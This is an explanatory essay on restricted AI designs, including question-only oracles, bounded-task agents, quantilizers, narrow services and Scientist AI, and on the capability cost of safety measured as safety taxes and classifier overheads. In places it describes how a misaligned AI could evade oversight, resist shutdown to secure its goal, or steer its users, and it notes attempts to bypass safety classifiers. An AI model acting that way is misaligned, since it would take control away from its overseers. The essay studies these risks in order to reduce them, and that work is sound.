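# Giving up AI capability for safety: when a coordinated group would do it, and what that means for restricted AI designs

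## The argument and its four premises

Developers can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer by limiting what it can do, for example by requiring a person to approve each of its actions, cutting it off from the internet, or training it for one narrow job. The limited system does less, costs more to run, or works more slowly than the best system the same developer could have built. Supporters of such systems often argue that a well-coordinated group of companies or governments would accept this loss, because the alternative carries a risk of disaster. This argument combines several claims, and a person can accept some while rejecting others.

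### Capability, danger and limits

The abilities that make an AI system useful are largely the same ones that would make it hard to stop. A system that can carry out a plan over several weeks could run a software project or pursue something its operators never wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evading oversight and executing long-term plans among the capabilities that could lead to a loss of human control. In the report's account, loss of control also requires a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, which is more likely if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. People can usually switch off a weak misaligned system, but misalignment in a stronger system does more damage and is harder to correct.

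Much of the present concern is about AI agents, which can take actions themselves instead of only producing text for a person to use or ignore, as a chatbot does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats this as the important difference from earlier generative models, because an agent's actions directly affect its surroundings and the other systems it connects to.

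Suppose someone wants to cut their household's energy bill. A system that only answers questions can compare tariffs and recommend one. The customer reads the recommendation, perhaps notices that it overlooks an exit fee, and decides whether to switch. An agent with access to the customer's email and bank account can cancel the old contract, sign a new one and redirect the payments overnight. This saves the customer an evening of work, but if the agent overlooks the exit fee, the customer learns of the mistake after the old contract has been cancelled. The same model could power both systems, but they differ in how much they can do before a person checks. Limiting a system to answering questions gives little protection to a customer who accepts every recommendation without reading it.

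The question-answering system is an example of a *restricted design*, an AI system whose builders deliberately limit its autonomy, goals, scope, planning horizon or channels of action to make it safer. The *unrestricted system* is the most capable one that developers could build with the same technology and no such limits. The *capability loss* is what people give up in performance, cost, scope or time by choosing the safer system.

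AI designs can be restricted to different degrees. Casper and Mindermann's ten principles for managing agents include least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, and interruptibility, which lets people stop it midway. An agent restricted in these ways is still useful. At the far end, as *What is it to solve the alignment problem* points out, developers could avoid an AI takeover by never building superintelligent AI, or by locking it in a secure box and never interacting with it, but they would then go without its benefits.

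The danger of a *catastrophe* might justify a large capability loss. In this argument, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, or an outcome of similar scale. Fraud, outages and bad advice do not count, however much harm they cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more broadly, including cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even the cases where it is impossible need not end in extinction. They would vary in severity, but people could not undo the results. Casper and Mindermann note that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, so a machine need not seize it.

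Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but supports continued monitoring of the abilities that would enable them. If that assessment is right, restricted designs protect against something improbable, and even a moderate loss of capability could outweigh their benefit.

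### The dispute over efficiency

The question of how much capability a safe AI system must give up took shape in the 2010s, when a fairly small group of researchers debated it in meetings, blogs and forums. In October 2013, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, met several outside critics. The critics included the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains the transcript.

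Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI argued that the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can, was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought a system built for safety from the start would have a very different architecture, as autopilot software does. Steinhardt saw the choice as more a matter of degree. He thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Building it in from the start would require the least technical work but much more effort to persuade developers.

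Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, considered a similar trade-off between technical and social effort. He wanted safe systems to be competitive, meaning nearly as efficient as anything else people could build. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other that available technology allows. It calls a system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want and leaves them in control of most of what it gains. In Christiano's simple model, output rises in proportion to efficiency, the user captures a share of it, and the rest goes to whatever other ends the system pursues.

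In that model, a user who runs a system with efficiency *e* and safety *s* captures *e* × *s*. Suppose a safe system costs twice as much as the cheapest alternative, so that *e* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, and an unsafe system has *e* = 1 and *s* = 0.8. The user gets 0.5 from the safe system and 0.8 from the unsafe one. A user who looks only at that return picks the unsafe system, and a fifth of its output then serves ends the user did not choose. If many users do the same and the systems reinvest what they earn, those ends gain influence each year.

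If AI systems were both efficient and safe, there would be no temptation to use unsafe ones, even if society coordinated badly. Christiano therefore looked for general methods of turning a powerful AI technique into a safe version of itself, ideally with overhead that grew more slowly than the project. He did not assume that this would succeed, but he thought that clearly showing that a technique had no efficient safe version would also be useful, because it would help convince the field to treat that technique with care.

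Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in these debates, thought that alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people want, would always add some cost. An AI that serves complicated human values is more complex than one with a simple goal, and developers have to design, maintain and secure the added parts. Each new version also risks losing the alignment of the last. Dai granted that efficient aligned systems are almost certainly possible, but he expected them to take far more time and money to build than unaligned ones. Because he expected this to happen for many messy reasons, he doubted that researchers would find the clean demonstration of difficulty that Christiano had in mind. Christiano agreed that there would be some cost but was unsure of its size, which he thought might plausibly be an extra 1,000% or an extra 0.1%.

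Researchers at MIRI hoped that a careful project would get ahead of unsafe ones and use its AI to end the danger they posed, because they did not think that matching them would be enough. MIRI (2017) described the likeliest route to a good outcome as a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed to end the period of acute risk, built by a project with enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* adds that MIRI was not itself trying to develop AGI at that point, and that "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, not the amount of work on alignment. This was also a restricted design, but it relied on a single project's lead instead of an agreement among many.

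In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much time such a project would need. He compared a project that cuts every corner with one that hurries where it can but keeps a better than 25% chance of success. He argued that, with the same ideas and similar computing power, the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He relied mostly on analogies, such as the nearly bug-free code that NASA wrote for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. These analogies make a delay plausible but are weak evidence for how long it would be.

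The estimate is still demanding. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* calls for a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors. If a project that cuts every corner takes four years, a careful one takes six or more, so a careless rival that starts a year later still finishes first.

Dai returned to the dispute in 2025. *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI* argues that MIRI's plan of around 2013, to build a world-altering AI, was a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai argues that a small team working quickly and in secret could not get enough outside scrutiny, and he points to cryptographic schemes with published security proofs that experts found insecure years later. He favours pausing or slowing AI development. MIRI has itself turned to international agreement. Its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty describes the race towards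 superintelligence as a coordination problem. The draft would bar the development of superintelligence while permitting narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

### The four premises

The argument for restricted designs that give up a great deal of capability has four premises:

1. Restricted designs are much safer than unrestricted systems.
2. They bring a large capability loss.
3. A coordinated group would accept that loss in return for the safety.
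4. Developers or states can achieve the kind of coordination this requires.

A *coordinated group* is a set of developers or states that can make a joint choice and hold one another to it. It might be two governments, or the few companies that build the most capable systems. The signatories of a shared declaration are not a coordinated group if each can quietly ignore it.

The conclusion is that restricted designs are viable, meaning that people could rely on them in practice to get much of the benefit of AI without a catastrophe. This conclusion depends on premises 1, 3 and 4. If premise 1 is false, the group gives up capability and remains in danger. If premise 3 is false, a group with full power to restrict AI builds the unrestricted system anyway. If premise 4 is false, every developer might prefer that all of them hold back, while none can trust the others to do so. Even with moderate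 confidence in each premise, confidence in all three together can be much lower. Someone who assigns 80% to premise 1, 80% to premise 3 given premise 1, and 80% to premise 4 given both should assign about 51% to all three.

Supporters of these designs concede premise 2, though they would be better off if it were false. It belongs in the argument because the size of the loss determines how much coordination a design needs. If a restricted system loses only a little compared with an unsafe one, fairly weak pressures may be enough to keep it in use. Christiano expected researchers and engineers to prefer projects they saw as good for human welfare, which would put unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. He thought this kind of informal coordination could make up for small losses.

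*Technical and social approaches to AI safety* estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. A few defectors could soon outweigh everyone else, so the group would have to prevent nearly all defection. Christiano therefore gave society a good chance of handling a 10% gap but a poor chance of handling a tenfold one.

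Technical progress and coordination can therefore replace each other to some extent. Reducing the capability loss makes an agreement easier to keep, and states that can enforce an agreement can accept less efficient designs. In principle, a group that prevented all unsafe investment could tolerate a loss of any size. But a bigger loss gives each member more reason to defect and leaves less time to respond, so coordination is hardest to achieve when it is most needed. A bigger loss also makes premise 3 less likely to hold, since a group that would give up a tenth of AI's benefits might refuse to give up nine tenths.

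### Should, would and could

Discussions of premises 3 and 4 often treat three questions as one: whether the group should accept the loss, whether it would, and whether it could keep that choice in force.

Whether the group *should* accept the loss depends on one's values, how likely a catastrophe is, how much restriction lowers that likelihood, and what people forgo in the meantime, such as medical advances that unrestricted systems might bring sooner.

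The claim that a coordinated group would give up capability for safety is a prediction about behaviour. Coordination lets a group act jointly, but the group can still choose badly. Governments that trusted one another completely might judge the risk small and agree to build the unrestricted system, or they might recognise the danger and still prefer the near-term gains.

The group *could* make its choice hold only if members knew what the others were building and had some way to respond to a breach. They would also need a way to deal with outsiders who never agreed to it.

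In its treaty proposal, MIRI argues that states should refrain from building superhuman AI with present methods, because doing so would most likely end in catastrophe. It argues that they could enforce a ban, because the hardware for training advanced AI passes through a few suppliers and inspectors can monitor large clusters of chips. To the objection that states lack the political will to agree, MIRI replies that a crisis or a surge of public support could change that quickly. This last answer is the least certain. A reader could accept that inspections would work and still doubt that Washington and Beijing will sign.

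Confusing these questions can lead to two opposite errors. One is to treat an argument against slowing down alone as an argument against slowing down together. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* relays the writer Scott Alexander's objection that if people who worry about safety slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and reckless developers will reach advanced AI first. If that is correct, it counts heavily against slowing down alone, but everyone might still do better by slowing down together. The other error is to treat the value of an agreement as evidence that one will come about. Casper and Mindermann write that coalitions are usually better placed to address AI risks than individual companies or countries. This is a good reason to want a coalition, but it isn't evidence that one will form. Likewise, showing that a perfectly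 coordinated group would choose restricted designs establishes premise 3, but premise 4 still needs a separate argument.

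## How capability losses are defined and measured

The size of a capability loss depends on which two systems people compare. The argument for restricted designs compares the safer system with the unrestricted one. Writers on AI safety also use two narrower measures. The *safety tax*, often called the alignment tax, is the extra cost of a safe system over an equally useful unsafe one. The *efficiency gap* is how much more the safe system costs than the cheapest system that does the same task, as a ratio or a percentage. Both measures compare the cost of doing the same work, while a capability loss also includes work that the safer system never does or finishes too late to be useful.

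### Ratios of cost and shares of output

The simple model in Christiano's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* uses two measures that he calls crude. Efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system able to do a task, divided by the cost of the system in question. Safety is the expected share of a system's output that its user keeps.

Because safety is an expected value, a system that always diverts a fifth of its output has a safety of 0.8, and so does a system with a one-in-five chance of diverting everything. Someone who cares only about average returns can treat the two alike, but someone who fears a catastrophe cannot, because only the second risks a total loss. Christiano notes that many futurists expect real systems to fall close to 0 or 1, in which case a middling score expresses uncertainty about which kind of system one has.

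The efficiency measure is easier to work with. Suppose checking a company's software for errors costs $1,000 with the unrestricted system. With a safe system that has a 10% gap, the same work costs $1,100, which is an efficiency of about 91%. If the safe system costs $10,000 instead, its efficiency is 10%, so "10% efficiency" is a much larger loss than a "10% gap".

Converting a price ratio into a delay requires an assumption about how fast prices fall. If the price of a task falls by a factor *r* each year, a safe system that costs *g* times as much is log *g* / log *r* years behind. Suppose the price of the software check falls tenfold a year. Six months ago the check cost about $3,160 on the unrestricted system, so a safe system that is six months behind costs about 3.2 times as much as the unrestricted system does now. If prices only halve each year, the same ratio means a delay of 20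 months.

| Safe system's price for the $1,000 check | Efficiency | Delay if prices fall tenfold a year | Delay if prices halve each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 (10% gap) | 91% | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| $3,160 | 32% | 6 months | 20 months |
| $10,000 (10 times dearer) | 10% | 12 months | 40 months |

Inefficiency can also delay a project instead of making it more expensive. Christiano imagines AI development so fast that the first developer could take over the world in a week. A safe system with a tenth of the efficiency would need ten weeks, and the nine-week delay would matter only if a rival was close behind. He thinks this scenario is unlikely. In a project that would otherwise take a year, the same inefficiency would add nine years.

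These conversions fail when no amount of money makes the restricted system do the task. If a system succeeds on one attempt in ten, and its user can recognise a success, then 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one, so the user can recover the lost performance by paying for more attempts. If the system's chance of success is zero, extra attempts do not help and the cost ratio is infinite. An AI system without internet access cannot book a flight at any price. One that waits for a person to approve each action cannot stop a cyberattack that is over in seconds, and next year's version will not be able to either if it has the same restriction. These are losses of scope, and an accurate account has to list them separately instead of including them in a percentage.

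### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, distinguished three drawbacks of aligning a model in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the money and effort spent aligning it. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between training a model and having it aligned well enough to release.

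Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a fall in benchmark scores. Leike prefers to measure the extra computing power the aligned model needs to regain the old score. If it must produce two answers to every question and submit the better one, it uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although the extra compute is 30% if the first answer counts as one of the four. This method gives a figure in money, but it fails on tasks where more attempts don't help.

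Leike drew on OpenAI's early experience to estimate the other two taxes. He guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on model size, so it would be a smaller share of a larger model's cost. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do similar work in three.

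How much a given tax matters depends on what the AI is used for. Leike thought that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling AI in a competitive market. He was far less worried about a tax on AI systems that do alignment research. If that research costs 1% of the budget for a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises the cost to 11%. He considered a tenfold or even hundredfold tax potentially acceptable there, as long as it does not compound from one generation of models to the next.

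Developers can also exchange one tax for another. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company chose a performance tax on people with biology questions over a time tax on everyone. It also incurred a development tax. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

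### How the tax changes with capability

A single percentage describes the tax at one moment, but the tax may rise or fall as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats it as a function of capability. Each level of capability requires some level of safety to avert the danger. The tax is the total resources that go into that level of safety divided by the total that go into that level of capability, both measured in dollars or researcher-months. It can then be plotted against capability.

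Some safety problems have lasting solutions, like fire-resistant materials for buildings. If finding such a solution costs $5 billion and applying it costs almost nothing, the tax falls from 50% to 5% and then to 0.5% as total spending on capability grows from $10 billion to $100 billion and then to $1 trillion. In this case, a group has to keep its agreement only until someone finds the solution and everyone has it. After that, members have little reason to defect and the agreement can lapse.

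Other problems return in new forms, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. If safety always costs a tenth as much as capability, the curve of its relative cost is flat, but the safety bill still grows from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion as capability spending rises. The group can write a simple rule and plan for it, but has to enforce that rule for as long as the technology exists, because members will always be tempted to skip the payment.

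The curve can also keep rising. Suppose a person checks each piece of an AI system's work for $10. The check adds 10% to the cost when the AI's work costs $100, and 1,000% when it costs $1. Christiano made the general point that involving people carries a larger penalty as AI becomes cheaper relative to human labour. A group facing such a curve needs ever stronger enforcement, or an agreement to stop at some level of capability.

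Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to stop rising eventually. Once a technology is mature, nothing important is left to discover about making it stronger or safer, and the tax settles at a constant level. A powerless technology needs no safety work, so the tax usually peaks somewhere between these two stages. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by its suddenness, its duration, and the long-run level of the tax. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to meet, while one of 1,000 times the spending on capability would take very serious coordination. A sudden jump in capability could leave a period in which almost all new work has to be safety work.

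Safety also comes in degrees, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk that people might tolerate. The curves lie close together where engineers understand a danger well, but they may lie far apart for AI. In that case, a group that agreed to give up 10% would know the size of its loss but not how much risk remained.

The follow-up *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) tentatively places the peak of AI's safety tax at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. Weaker systems would find it hard to build an independent power base. By the time much stronger ones arrive, researchers and their AI tools will probably have worked out how to supervise them. In between, AI may speed up capability research far more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to score automatically.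 AI might also help people coordinate, but that would lower the peak only if the help came early enough.

In a reply to the essay, Will Aldred questioned whether AI systems would become good at philosophy by default, since the systems of 2024 improved most in subjects with clear right answers. Cotton-Barratt answered that making stronger systems safe requires only a weaker skill, reasoning well about factual questions that can't be tested directly. If AI systems are slow to acquire even that skill, the tax could stay high for longer than Cotton-Barratt expects.

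### Measured overheads of present safeguards

Most published measurements concern safeguards that developers add to an otherwise unrestricted model. One common safeguard, a classifier, is a separate AI system that reads a conversation and blocks the answer if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to bypass it but refused many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that an improved version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

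Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce the computation needed for checking by doing it in two stages. A probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, screens every exchange. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or word fragment, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a classifier that needs more computation.

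The researchers ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of requests. It used 3.5% as much compute as the older design, and Anthropic puts its total overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to another model, Claude Opus 4.0. The apparent fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design alongside the new one, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the fall must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the threshold they set for triggering the classifiers.

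A small average loss can also include large losses for some users. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its much broader classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in those cases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside testers, including Vals AI, which gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% when the weaker model answered refused questions and 74.92% when each refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change in scoring lowered the result from 93.18% to 55.56%. Programmers lost little, but a scientist whose software had no fallback lost a great deal. The testers could not measure the full loss because they had no access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

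Such figures become outdated quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced biology diversions by about 85%, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Adjustments can also increase interventions. In June, the company had trained a stricter classifier to block one bypass, and it flagged more harmless coding requests as a result.

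Safety training changes the model itself and can reduce its capability more than adding a classifier does. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took models that other researchers had trained to reason step by step and trained them further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Before this safety training, the main model, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4% accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful requests. Training on examples with long written reasoning reduced harmful answers to 30.8% and accuracy to 56.3%. Training on short, fixed refusals reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model had learned to reason.

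The capability loss varied widely between models. With the long-reasoning examples, a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 lost only one point on the science questions. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly. These were small academic experiments on models from early 2025, with safety training added as a separate last step. They show that careless safety training can cause large losses, but not that safety requires them.

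Later work tries to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes selecting examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for answers that a program can check. It defines the tax as how much a model's reasoning score falls from before to after safety training, or zero if the score does not fall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods had reduced the tax but still left a slight loss.

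Developers can also remove dangerous material before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A less strict version, which used a classifier to review suspicious documents in the final phase of training, added less than 1% to the computing required. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities, and the filtered models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the missing material. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

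Filtering training data is meant to reduce a model's capability in one subject only. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that learn from protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others. The full loss would fall on users such as vaccine researchers, who need the model for viral proteins. The same paper estimates that undoing this kind of filtering in a language model would cost less than $100, so it offers little protection against anyone with the data and skill to retrain the model.

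### The case for a negative tax

Safety training sometimes makes a model more useful, so some researchers think the tax can be negative. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones people prefer. A raw language model only continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If many safety techniques worked like this, companies would adopt them out of self-interest, without needing an agreement.

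Critics reply that this comparison uses the wrong baseline. RLHF can teach a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, but a developer could train only for the first. Compared with that purely helpful model, the safer one refuses some requests that users wanted answered, and any check that runs alongside it uses extra computing power. Leike acknowledges that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may add their own tax.

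Evidence from reasoning models is also mixed. The paper that introduced the long-reasoning safety examples reported that training on them improved some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on a sample of the same data and found that it did worse on all three of their tests.

The critics have the stronger argument about restricted designs. A developer tempted to break an agreement would build the most useful system it could, so its unrestricted system would include any safety technique that improved the product. The capability loss, measured against the best system anyone could build, can therefore be zero but not negative. Research that improves both safety and usefulness is still valuable because it makes even careless developers' systems safer.

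### Safeguards and restricted designs

The measured overheads are mostly small, but they come from systems that keep nearly all their freedom to act. Anthropic says Fable 5 can work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model, and the model's classifiers intervene only on certain topics. The 1% overhead of the newer classifiers comes from monitoring a model for requests about weapons. It does not include what users would lose if the model had to wait for approval, stop after an hour or stay off the internet.

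Classifiers and filtered data mainly stop people from misusing a model, whereas restricted designs are meant to keep people in control of the AI itself. If a safeguard against misuse causes only a small capability loss, that is therefore weak evidence that a restricted design will too.

Benchmarks such as GPQA would miss much of the loss. A system that can only answer questions may get full marks for explaining how to run an experiment, but a person still has to run it.

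## Restricted designs and what each gives up

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency, the ability to act on the world to achieve goals, as a matter of degree. In this account, agency depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A highly intelligent system with no affordances is like a person with locked-in syndrome, who can think but cannot move. Most restricted designs try to keep the intelligence and limit something else.

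### Systems that only answer questions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *oracle* for a system that only answers questions. Its builders can keep it in a "box", cut off from the internet and machinery, so that it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. This removes the danger that the system carries out a harmful plan before anyone has seen it. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a similar design that he called *tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

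This protection works best when people can easily check the answers. If an oracle finds the prime factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to confirm the result, but a plan for reforming a bank has no such test. Gwern Branwen collects further difficulties in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An answer might leave out a drawback, and users who trust the system may not look for it. An oracle might also steer its users towards questions that are easy to answer. Even an oracle that works perfectly gives its operator a great deal of power, which the operator could misuse.

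*Tools want to become agents* describes another problem with asking an AI for plans. Suppose a company asks for the best way to double its sales with the resources it controls. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge of sales.

An oracle only answers questions, so its users give up having it act on the answers. They lose little when the answer is all they need, as with a proof or a forecast, but they lose a lot when the work consists mostly of doing things, such as repairing a company's software or running a laboratory robot.

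How much a system loses also depends on whether it can look things up. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in November 2025 that its model Kimi K2 Thinking, without tools, answered 23.9% of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. With web search and the ability to run code, it answered 44.9%. A strictly boxed oracle would lose that gain, while a less strict one could keep most of it by searching a stored copy of the web and running its code in isolation. The comparison measures what a system loses by being boxed, but not what is lost by leaving all further action to people.

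### Systems confined to one bounded task

Yudkowsky proposed limiting a system's goals while still letting it act. His task-directed AI carries out orders from people, each of which can be satisfied with a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Make a thousand doses of this vaccine" qualifies, but "Keep the population healthy" doesn't, because more money, data and influence would always help. A system with an open-ended goal has a lasting reason to gather power and to prevent people from switching it off, and a bounded task is meant to remove that reason. MIRI's "minimal aligned AGI" was meant to be roughly this kind of system.

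Wording a task as a bounded goal is not enough to make it safe. A system told to fill a bucket might be 99% sure that the bucket is full and then try to become 99.9% sure, for instance by stopping anyone from moving it. Yudkowsky therefore also wanted the system to have few side effects, let people abort its plans, and stop searching once it has a plan that is good enough.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, gave the last of these limits a mathematical form in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the plans that an ordinary actor might try and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, whereas a maximiser picks the best plan it can find. If ordinary plans cause an expected harm *c*, the quantilizer's plan causes an expected harm of at most *c*/*q*, which is 100 times *c* when *q* is 1%. A maximiser's expected harm has no such bound.

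How much capability a quantilizer loses depends on how plan quality is distributed. Suppose there are 10,000 plans for a delivery route, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best plan scores almost 100 and the top 1% average about 99.5, so the quantilizer loses almost nothing. But if only one of 10,000 drug designs works, a maximiser that can recognise it picks it every time, while the quantilizer picks it once in a hundred. The quantilizer therefore loses the most capability in the search for rare breakthroughs, which is where people hope for the most from advanced AI.

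A task-directed AI also cannot do jobs with no natural end, such as managing a company, unless a person keeps dividing them into tasks. Nobody has measured how much capability the design gives up in total, because nobody knows how to specify "few side effects" precisely enough to build it in full.

### Many narrow services in place of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services. One service might translate documents, while others design circuits or test the designs. Each receives a bounded task with limited time and resources, delivers its result and stops. Such services could even develop new AI. Since no single system combines broad abilities with a long-term goal of its own, no single agent could take control.

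Drexler expected this arrangement to win economically, because companies want particular jobs done and can test a specialised product more easily than a general one. If he is right, the arrangement gives up almost no capability.

Critics say that capability is lost in the handoffs between services. If a project passes through ten services in sequence, and each produces a usable result 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time unless someone finds and repairs the failures. A single agent overseeing the whole project also makes mistakes, but it can notice at step eight that step three went wrong, and go back. Adding a service that supervises all the others solves this problem, but it makes the system close to a single agent again.

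The market has so far favoured general-purpose models, which one company can sell to programmers, lawyers and students. Specialised models can compete with them. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) reports Thomson Reuters' results for Thomson, a model it has developed since buying an AI start-up in 2024. Thomson performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on a range of legal and general benchmarks, and better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

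This is weak support for Drexler. Opus 4.8 was already weaker than Anthropic's Fable 5. Thomson is also a large language model that does well on general tests, so it is specialised but not narrow in Drexler's sense. The result shows that a specialist company can come close to the leaders in its own field, but it gives little evidence about what happens when a job crosses several fields.

### Scientist AI

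Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build a system he calls Scientist AI. The 2025 proposal lists three uses for it: helping human scientists, blocking dangerous actions by AI agents, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent without having any goals, including unintended ones.

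Scientist AI is built around a Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Its training data separate facts from claims. A measured temperature is recorded as a fact, but for a politician's forecast, the only fact recorded is that the politician made it. The Predictor has to estimate whether the forecast is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of the evidence. This separation is meant to let the system learn from human writing without imitating human motives such as self-preservation.

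Training also never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about. Otherwise it could learn to make its own predictions come true, which LawZero compares to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. Developers therefore have to give up any training that rewards a model for its effects on the world. They can't even choose between two versions based on how well each did after release.

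The Predictor can answer directly or average over several possible explanations, and training penalises it if the two answers disagree. *Latent Coherence* (2026) identifies this agreement with the law of total probability:

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*z*) × *P*(*X* given *z*)

Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of having flu, and fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of those without. A consistent system must give the chance of fever as 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%. If it gives 60% when the doctor asks for that chance directly, its answer depends on how the question is phrased.

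Separate code, called the scaffold, handles searches and other actions. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a harm the designers have named. It measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the harm happens to the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a toxin, and answering would raise the chance of a poisoning from 1% to 30%. The log-odds would rise from about −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of about 3.7. If the designers have set the limit at 1, the system withholds the answer.

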